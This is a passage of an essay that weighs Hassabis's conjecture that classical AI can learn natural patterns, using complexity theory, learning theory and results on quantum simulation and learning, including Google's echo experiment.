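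Nobody has proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. Even if P differs from NP, NP-complete problems could have short, useful advice, so Hassabis is right that precompute adds some nuance. But most theorists would be very surprised if precompute made NP-complete problems easy. The theorem also concerns only networks that are right on every input, so it doesn't rule out a network that solves most of the cases that come up in practice, as AlphaFold does with proteins.

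### How much approximation helps

Hassabis told Manyika that precompute can seemingly answer some very complex questions "approximately optimally in P (polynomial) time". Some NP-hard problems do become easy when approximate answers are acceptable. For example, choosing the most valuable set of items that a rucksack can carry is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can get within 1% of the best value, or within any other fixed percentage.

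Other problems have a threshold beyond which approximation becomes NP-hard. The Max Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Physicists meet the same problem in magnets whose atoms tend to point the opposite way from their neighbours. Assigning each point to a group by coin toss cuts half the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible cut.

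In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that nobody can guarantee noticeably more than the 1995 algorithm does in polynomial time unless P equals NP. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture gives similar limits for a range of optimisation problems. He also quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years and noted that OpenAI had also proved the limits for Max Cut and related problems directly, without using the conjecture. If the best division of a network cuts 1,000 links, the 1995 algorithm cuts at least 878, but guaranteeing 880 out of every 1,000 on all networks is NP-hard.

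Some problems are hard to approximate even roughly. The Closest Vector Problem is to find the point of a regular grid in many dimensions that is nearest to a given location. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson lists an OpenAI model's proof that approximating the answer is hard even when the permitted error factor grows as a power of the problem's size.

These theorems concern guarantees that hold for every input, and neither AlphaFold nor AlphaGo has such a guarantee. The theorems show that a defender of the conjecture can't assume a problem becomes easy when an approximate solution is enough, because that depends on the problem and on how good the approximation must be. They don't show that any natural system is hard to approximate.

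### Simple rules that no efficient learner can find

P and NP concern solving a problem that is already stated, but the conjecture also requires a learner to discover the rule. In 1984 Leslie Valiant gave the standard definition of efficient learning, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner sees examples drawn at random from some distribution, each labelled by an unknown rule from a known family. It must produce a model that does well on new examples from the same distribution.

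The definition has two parameters. The accuracy parameter, ε, is the share of new examples the model may get wrong. The confidence parameter, δ, is the permitted chance that the model exceeds that error rate because its training examples were unrepresentative. A family of rules is efficiently learnable if one algorithm succeeds for every rule in the family, every distribution of examples and every choice of ε and δ, in time polynomial in the size of the examples, the size of the rule, 1/ε and 1/δ.

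A short calculation shows how many examples are enough. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting m random examples. If the family contains N rules, the chance that any bad rule fits them all is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. This is below δ whenever m is at least

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose each example has 50 features and the rule requires certain features to be present and others to be absent. Each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3⁵⁰ possible rules. About 1,200 examples, out of some 10¹⁵ possible combinations of features, are enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence. Finding a rule that fits the examples is also easy, because the learner can start with every possible condition and cross out those that a positive example violates.

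Simple rules don't require much data, because a rule with a short description belongs to a small family. This supports Hassabis's intuition that a system with structure is learnable. But the calculation assumes that the learner can find a rule that fits its examples, and for some simple rules there appears to be no efficient way to do that.

A chip can apply a pseudorandom function, which is a scrambling rule controlled by a secret key. Anyone with the key can quickly compute the output for any input. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the outputs from coin tosses, even after seeing the outputs for many inputs it chooses. No efficient learner can therefore predict the output for a new input noticeably better than chance, because doing so would distinguish the chip's outputs from coin tosses.

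With a 128-bit key and a single yes-or-no output for each input, the formula gives about 1,900 examples for the same accuracy and confidence. But there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Training on other chips beforehand wouldn't help, because each new chip can have its own random key.

Michael Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that an efficient way to learn some ordinary families of rules, including those computed by certain small neural networks, could be used to break cryptosystems such as RSA. This holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. So if those cryptosystems are secure, a neural network can represent some rules that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

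If pseudorandom functions exist, the chip is a counterexample to the literal reading of the conjecture, because it is a physical object that follows a short rule and no efficient classical learner can predict its behaviour. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. They can't exist if P equals NP, and they might not exist even if P doesn't equal NP, since a cipher must be hard to break for almost every key, not only in the worst case.

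Recent events are a reason to take this condition seriously. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A few days earlier, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, had described an AI-discovered attack on certain structured lattice problems, which underlie newer ciphers. That attack needs a quantum computer, so it doesn't provide the classical learner that the conjecture requires, and less structured lattice problems apparently remain unbroken. Breaking particular ciphers wouldn't be enough to make the literal reading true, because every candidate for a pseudorandom function would have to fail, including those nobody has invented yet.

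Hassabis could answer that engineers deliberately make these chips unpredictable, and that he has already named man-made things as a possible exception. This is a reasonable defence of the restricted reading, but it would be stronger with an argument that natural selection never produces anything similar. Selection sometimes favours unpredictability. For example, a moth that flies erratically is harder for a bat to catch. The moth probably relies on plain randomness, though, and a model could still learn the statistics of its flight. Nobody has shown that a natural system hides a simple rule as well as a good cipher does.

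### Shortcuts and forward simulation

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created Mathematica, has a different objection. He argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* (Wolfram) that many systems are computationally irreducible, which means that nothing can predict what they will do much faster than following them step by step. Such a system is itself performing a computation, and he holds that no predictor can perform a more sophisticated kind. He concludes that AI can't "solve science".

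Wolfram tested a neural network on a cellular automaton with a single row of cells. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers. He trained it on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, then gave it the first half of each test pattern and asked it to continue. It did well where the behaviour was simple. Where the behaviour was complex, it was often roughly right but missed the details, and small errors made everything after them worse.

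Hassabis told Fridman that running such a system forward would "probably be efficient enough". He is right if "efficient" means polynomial time. Following 64 cells for 64 steps takes 4,096 cell updates, and doubling both numbers quadruples the work. Wolfram agrees that an AI able to run the rule could predict everything, though he stresses the effort this would take. They disagree about whether shortcuts exist, but predicting a system without shortcuts can still be in P.

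Complexity theory makes part of Wolfram's idea precise. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting one very simple automaton, Rule 110, is "P-complete", which makes it one of the hardest problems in P to speed up by doing many calculations at once. Most researchers believe that such problems can't be sped up drastically this way. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs only a fixed number of steps in sequence, so it would need such a speed-up to predict a much later state of the automaton in one pass.

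Forward simulation also takes polynomial time only if the number of steps counts towards the size of the problem. A request for the state of an automaton after 10³⁰ steps takes one line to write down, but the simulation would take at least 10³⁰ updates. A formal version of the conjecture would have to specify whether the size of a forecasting problem depends on the number of steps or only on the number of digits needed to write that number down.

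Hassabis's answer also leaves out much of what made AlphaFold impressive. AlphaFold is useful because it predicts a protein's final shape in seconds or minutes without following every movement of the atoms. If the only efficient model of a system is a step-by-step simulation, a learning algorithm adds little once somebody knows the rule. Wolfram believes, however, that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of predictable behaviour where shortcuts exist, and that AI can help to find them. This fits the practical reading of the conjecture if the pockets include what scientists want to know.

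### Prediction and explanation

Even a learner that meets Valiant's definition may not have discovered much. Aaronson has pointed out that PAC learning requires a learner to predict examples from the same distribution as its training data, but not to explain them. The model can take any form, including one nobody can interpret.

A network trained on centuries of planetary positions as seen from Earth might predict next year's positions extremely well, which is all PAC learning requires. Newton's law of gravity also gives those positions, but it accounts for the tides and the path of a spacecraft too, which were not in the training data. AlphaFold 3 had learned where ATP usually goes in natural proteins, and it still placed ATP in binding sites that researchers had ruined, because the altered proteins came from a different distribution. Those errors would not count against a conjecture that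 required only PAC learning. But Hassabis says patterns can be "discovered and modelled", and discovering a pattern seems to mean finding a rule that still holds when conditions change.

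## Are there quantum patterns that classical AI cannot learn?

In his Cambridge lecture, Hassabis used AlphaFold as evidence that classical computers can model quantum systems. Proteins work at the atomic scale, he said, so one might expect to need quantum simulations to find their structures, yet a neural network approximated them. An audience member asked whether any biological process is out of reach. Hassabis answered that if physics can solve a problem and there is structure to learn, one could probably reverse engineer a model from enough examples. He saw no theoretical reason why a classical system couldn't then make the predictions.

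AlphaFold doesn't calculate the quantum mechanics that determines how a protein's atoms bond. It learned from structures measured in laboratories, which already reflect those quantum effects. A folded shape is also a static property, describing the protein after it has settled. Predicting quantum dynamics, or how a quantum state changes over time, is generally much harder.

Maria Spiropulu, a particle physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, make the same distinction in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026). They call the claim that classical AI can learn natural objects "only partially correct". They write that classical methods can sometimes approximate the static properties of a molecule in its lowest-energy state, but are insufficient for dynamics.

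### Why exact simulation becomes so expensive

Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes. At eight bytes each, the amplitudes of 30 qubits take up about 9 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold. Fifty qubits need 9,000 terabytes, and 65 qubits need 295 million terabytes.

The number of possibilities is only part of the difficulty. Fifty coins also have 2⁵⁰ possible outcomes, but a computer can simulate tossing them by choosing heads or tails 50 times, without tracking the other outcomes. This doesn't work for qubits, because their amplitudes can be positive, negative or complex, so different routes to the same outcome can cancel or reinforce one another. A program that samples only a few routes gets a poor estimate when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

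Classical computers can simulate many quantum systems efficiently. If the qubits are only weakly entangled, meaning that the state of one part depends little on the others, a compressed representation called a tensor network can store the whole state. For other systems, all known classical methods need computing resources that grow exponentially with the system's size, but nobody has proved that no efficient method exists.

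### Quantum systems that classical programs can learn

Some theorems support Hassabis's conjecture. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved in *Science* that a classical algorithm can learn to predict properties of many quantum systems in their lowest-energy state. The algorithm is trained on Hamiltonians paired with measured properties of their lowest-energy states, and it predicts those properties for a new Hamiltonian. The theorem requires a gap between the lowest energy and the next one up. While the gap stays open, a small change in the Hamiltonian causes only a small change in the properties, so the algorithm can interpolate between examples.

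The number of examples in the original theorem grows roughly as n^(1/ε), where n is the size of the system and ε is the permitted error. With an error of 0.1, doubling the size multiplies the number of examples by about a thousand. *Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems* (Bandyopadhyay, Molteni and colleagues, 2026) reviews two later improvements that use extra knowledge, such as the system's geometry. Lewis and colleagues reduced the growth to the logarithm of n, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number of examples. Wanner and colleagues removed the dependence on size for a fixed error.

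Requiring a gap is a serious restriction, because the gap can close at a transition between phases of matter, where some of the most interesting unsolved problems lie. But where the theorem applies, it supports Hassabis's conjecture with a proof that a classical learner succeeds on a whole family of quantum systems, which AlphaFold can't provide.

Huang, Sitan Chen and John Preskill also proved that an algorithm can learn to predict the average result of a measurement after a quantum process, given the starting state. The algorithm treats the process as a black box, however complicated it is. The proof assumes random starting states in which the qubits are independent. Any part of the answer that depends on many qubits at once then tends to be small, because each extra qubit divides its average squared contribution by three. For a measurement with results between −1 and 1, leaving out everything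 that involves more than ten qubits adds less than 1/59,000 to the average squared error. The algorithm can learn the rest in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the number of qubits but much more slowly than an exponential. Because the guarantee concerns the average, the predictions can still be badly wrong for particular starting states.

### How data can replace a calculation

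A learner can sometimes predict things that no classical computer could feasibly calculate from scratch. Suppose a quantum circuit has one dial, which rotates a qubit by an angle x. The average result of a measurement then has the form

a + b cos x + c sin x.

Calculating a, b and c from a description of the circuit might take a classical computer longer than the age of the universe. But anyone who measures the average at three settings of the dial can work them out, and can then use a pocket calculator to predict the average at any other setting.

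Wang, Du and Tao studied circuits with many dials in *Learnable yet not simulable* (2026). With d dials the formula can have 3ᵈ terms, or about 3.5 billion for 20 dials. Learning is feasible if a few terms account for most of the answer. They defined a measure of how widely the answer is spread over the terms and proved that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with that measure. Under standard assumptions, they also proved that classical models can efficiently learn some families of circuits that no classical algorithm can efficiently simulate from the circuit's description alone. Their numerical tests, with up to 80 qubits, agreed with the theory.

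So a quantum system that is hard to simulate isn't automatically a counterexample to the conjecture. The result doesn't fully support Hassabis either, because the training method uses a quantum computer both to supply the data and to pick out the important terms. Only the finished model is classical. Wang and colleagues also proved that, for some families whose answers spread over too many terms, every classical learner needs exponentially many examples.

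Quantum states that are hard to simulate may also be harder for neural networks to learn in practice. In *Comparing Classical Simulation and Sample-Based Learning of Quantum Systems*, d'El-Rey, Vallejos and de Melo (2026) trained a network on measurements of 10-qubit states. When they restricted how freely the network could adjust, its errors grew with the states' entanglement. But measuring ten qubits has only 1,024 possible outcomes, so this is weak evidence about large systems.

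### What would count as a counterexample

Robbie King took up the conjecture in *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, a December 2025 essay on the physics blog Quantum Frontiers. He starts with the best-known demonstrations of quantum computers beating classical ones, in which the quantum computer prepares a highly entangled state and measures it many times. In 2024 a Google chip did this in minutes, for a case that would take the best classical computers 10²⁵ years. King argues that this isn't a counterexample, because the list of results looks featureless and a second run produces an apparently unrelated list. An experiment therefore has no prediction to confirm, which he takes to mean that there is no pattern for AI to discover. This agrees with Hassabis's contrast between patterns and randomness.

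King also sets aside single unsolved problems, such as the electronic structure of FeMoco, a cluster of atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. A single molecule has a fixed size, so the computation needed to solve it may be large but doesn't grow. Systems with only a few adjustable parameters are also poor candidates, because a learner can interpolate between examples. With ten settings per parameter, two parameters give 100 combinations, while 65 give 10⁶⁵.

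A real counterexample, on King's account, would be a family of quantum systems of every size N, with a number of parameters that grows polynomially with N. Some measurable signal would have to meet three conditions:

- A quantum computer can compute the signal efficiently. This rules out signals that shrink exponentially with N. Detecting a signal of size 2⁻ᴺ takes about 4ᴺ measurements, or 10³⁰ for N = 50.
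- At least an ideal quantum computer can verify the answer. An average over repeated measurements qualifies, because anyone can repeat the experiment and compare.
- The signal is hard to compute classically for typical, randomly chosen parameters, and not only in the worst case.

King says only that every efficient classical model might fail to learn such a signal, even with training data. He is right to be cautious, because a problem that is hard without data isn't necessarily hard with it, as the circuit with one dial shows.

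### Google's echo experiment

King's candidate for the first such signal comes from *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025), a paper by Google Quantum AI and its collaborators. On a chip with 103 working qubits, they ran a random circuit forwards, flipped one qubit, ran the circuit backwards, and measured a different qubit some distance away. Without the flip, the backward run would exactly undo the forward run. With the flip, the disturbance spreads, and the measured qubit may not return to its starting state. The average result is an out-of-time-order correlator, or OTOC. In the harder "second-order" version, they ran the forward-and-backward sequence twice with another operation in between, which lets many more routes interfere.

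The team varied the random gates and tested how well the chip reproduced the differences between circuits. With 40 qubits, they could check it against exact classical calculations, which took three hours per circuit. For the part of the signal that comes from the extra interference, the chip's results correlated with the exact values at about 0.97, compared with about 0.59 for an approximate classical method.

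They then ran circuits with 65 qubits and 23 layers of gates. They had no exact answers to check the results against, so they projected the accuracy from smaller circuits and got a correlation of roughly 0.88 to 0.94. Each circuit took 2.1 hours on the chip. They estimated that the best classical method would need 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer, about 13,000 times as long.

Better classical algorithms have overturned earlier claims that classical computers could not simulate a quantum experiment. In *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026) tested a method that had overturned such claims and found that it already failed on circuits with 23 qubits. Most of these researchers work at Google, which ran the experiment.

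Liu, Quek and colleagues posed a more serious challenge in November 2026. Their paper, *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics*, presented a polynomial-time method for computing both versions of the signal on typical random circuits. It works for qubits in a line, whereas Google's are in a two-dimensional grid. Chaos usually makes simulation harder, but here it helps because most contributions to the signal fluctuate rapidly and cancel out. The number of contributions that matter grows polynomially with time in a line but faster than polynomially in a grid, so whether a classical computer can efficiently simulate Google's experiment is still open. The method's efficiency rests on a physical assumption that Liu and colleagues support with theoretical arguments and numerical tests. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026)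 gives a rigorous guarantee, but only for the simpler signal.

There is therefore evidence for King's third condition, but no proof. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) notes that OTOC circuits are "BQP-complete", or as hard as anything a quantum computer can do efficiently, but this is a worst-case result. *A simplified version of the quantum OTOC⁽²⁾ problem* (2025) only conjectures that typical circuits are hard. Google also compared against programs that work from a description of the circuit, so it didn't test a classical learner trained on measured examples.

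Random circuits on a chip matter only to the literal reading of the conjecture, since no selection process shaped them. But similar signals may help researchers study natural molecules. Chemists learn about molecular structure from how atomic nuclei respond to magnetic pulses, and Google's researchers have used OTOCs to interpret such responses in small molecules. Spiropulu and Neven hope to extend this to proteins, whose nuclear spins have complex quantum dynamics even at room temperature. If they are right, a classical network could predict a protein's shape but not the dynamics of its nuclear spins.

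### A rule that a classical computer can find but not use

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues proved a result that applies directly to learning. Their learner has to predict how a quantum system with an unknown Hamiltonian changes over time. The Hamiltonian is a sum of terms, each involving a few neighbouring qubits, and the number of terms grows in proportion to the number of qubits. The procedure has three steps:

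1. The learner receives training examples. Each one gives a simple starting state, a time chosen at random between 0 and some long time T, and a list of average measurement results at that time.
2. A classical computer discovers the Hamiltonian. It keeps only the examples with very short times, when each average has changed by an amount roughly proportional to the time elapsed. The rate of change depends on the Hamiltonian's coefficients in a simple way, so the computer can solve for them. If short times made up one ten-thousandth of the range, a million examples would include about 100 useful ones.
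3. A quantum computer evaluates the rule. Given a new starting state and time, it simulates the Hamiltonian and estimates the averages.

The third step is difficult for a classical computer. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use a Hamiltonian whose natural evolution carries out a quantum computation. Some qubits act as a clock that tracks which step the computation has reached. Predicting the system over long times can therefore be as hard as any problem in BQP.

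Suppose a classical learner could nevertheless make these predictions in polynomial time. Its training examples depend on the size of the system but not on the question someone asks later, so they count as advice in the sense of P/poly. Every problem in BQP would then be in P/poly, which most researchers doubt. If they are right, no amount of computation done in advance would make such a learner possible, because P/poly sets no limit on the computation used to produce the advice.

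In this case, the law that governs the system is easy to discover, but a classical computer that has the exact law still can't work out its predictions. This also answers Hassabis's remark in Cambridge, since it gives a theoretical reason why having the right model might not be enough to make predictions.

The researchers constructed the hard Hamiltonian for this result, and nobody has shown that a natural material behaves like it. They also chose the distributions of starting states, so the result doesn't conflict with the earlier theorem about random starting states. A laboratory could in principle build such a system. If BQP isn't contained in P/poly, the system would be a counterexample to the literal reading, but not to the restricted one, because selection didn't produce it.

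Identifying a quantum rule from data can also be hard for a classical learner, even if it never has to evaluate the rule. *Quantum Machine Learning Advantages Beyond Hardness of Evaluation* (Molteni, Marshall and Dunjko, 2025) proves that for some families of quantum rules, no efficient classical algorithm of certain kinds can identify which rule from a known list produced the data, unless BQP lies in a low level of the polynomial hierarchy. The list has to be known because a classical learner could otherwise leave the learning to a quantum computer, by writing a quantum program that contains all the data and learns the rule when someone runs it.

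### The case for quantum AI

Hassabis reasons that because proteins fold quickly, a classical computer should be able to predict the result. Spiropulu and Neven argue instead that because nature is quantum and almost certainly creates its systems efficiently, a quantum computer must be able to simulate the process efficiently. Their argument is more convincing, because the speed of a quantum process shows that quantum hardware can carry it out quickly, but not that classical hardware can.

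Spiropulu and Neven also argue that AI will need quantum computers to produce training data. One of their examples is a fast particle slowing down in the hot, dense plasma of a fusion reactor. Experiments under these conditions last less than about a billionth of a second, and they estimate that one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A quantum computer could simulate the plasma instead. This is a good reason to build one, but it's compatible with much of what Hassabis says, because a classical network might learn the pattern once it had the data.

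The argument about quantum data is a greater threat to the conjecture. Measuring a quantum state destroys some of the information in it, and a classical computer can learn only from the measurement results. A quantum computer that receives the states directly can process several together before measuring them, and for some tasks it needs exponentially fewer examples. This advantage doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about BQP, because the classical learner lacks information rather than computing power. However, many of these advantages are for theoretical constructions, and it has been difficult to establish one on a real-world problem, according to *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI.

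Neven's job gives him a stake in the success of quantum computers, just as Hassabis has one in classical AI. Some of the essay's claims also have much less support than its theorems. For example, Spiropulu and Neven say that understanding dark matter and black holes will almost certainly require a quantum computer, but they offer little argument beyond the fact that nature is quantum.

### Do patternless problems need a quantum computer?

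Hassabis told his Cambridge audience that without structure in the natural numbers, "you would need a quantum computer to crack cryptography". This claim nearly reverses the role of structure in quantum computing.

Shor's factoring algorithm exploits a repeating pattern of remainders. For example, dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that number of steps gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number 2,048 bits long, the number of steps before the pattern repeats may be hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer can find it by making the wrong lengths cancel out. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that factoring such a number would take hours on a quantum computer and trillions of years on a classical supercomputer.

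A quantum computer is much less useful when a problem has no structure to exploit. Lov Grover's algorithm searches N unsorted possibilities in about √N steps, and theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better. Finding a 128-bit key this way would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, or 460 years at a billion steps a second. That is far fewer steps than trying every key, but the number still grows exponentially with the key's length, and doubling the length more than cancels the gain. Tomašev and colleagues add that such quadratic speed-ups often shrink or disappear once researchers account for all the practical overheads.

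In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, as Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*. The theorem is that, for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical one on most random inputs. It doesn't limit Shor's algorithm, because random data almost never has the repeating pattern that the algorithm needs. It also doesn't settle the status of Google's echo experiment, because it concerns how much data a computer must read, and a classical computer can read the whole description of a quantum circuit and still struggle to work out what the circuit does.

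This weakens Hassabis's argument from selection. Even if selection gives every natural system some structure, that structure might be the kind that only a quantum computer can exploit.

### Could something simpler lie beneath quantum theory?

Hassabis could also appeal to his suspicion, stated in Hassabis and Manyika, that quantum theory has a simpler underlying description that is easier to model classically. If he is right, quantum systems might seem hard to model only because we describe them in the wrong way.

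AlphaFold is not evidence for this, because standard quantum theory is compatible with proteins having predictable shapes. Even if a classical algorithm could efficiently perform every quantum computation, the theory's predictions would stay the same. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues is a small example, because they derived its much simpler description of some chaotic quantum systems from quantum theory.

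A simpler replacement for quantum theory would also have to account for the experiments that support it. In 1964 John Bell proved that, if experimenters can choose their measurements freely, no theory in which measurement results depend only on local causes can reproduce all of quantum theory's predictions. Experiments have repeatedly agreed with quantum theory, so the replacement would have to give up either the assumption of local causes or the assumption of free choice.

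To show that quantum theory is incomplete, Hassabis would need an experiment that contradicts it, and large quantum computers are a good way to look for one. Suppose classical computers can efficiently simulate whatever lies beneath quantum theory, but can't efficiently factor large numbers. Then no quantum computer could efficiently factor them either, however well its engineers corrected errors. If quantum computers kept failing beyond a certain size, and ordinary noise couldn't explain it, Hassabis's suspicion would become much more plausible. If a quantum computer factored a 2,048-bit number in a few hours, he would need a fast classical factoring method to defend the idea.
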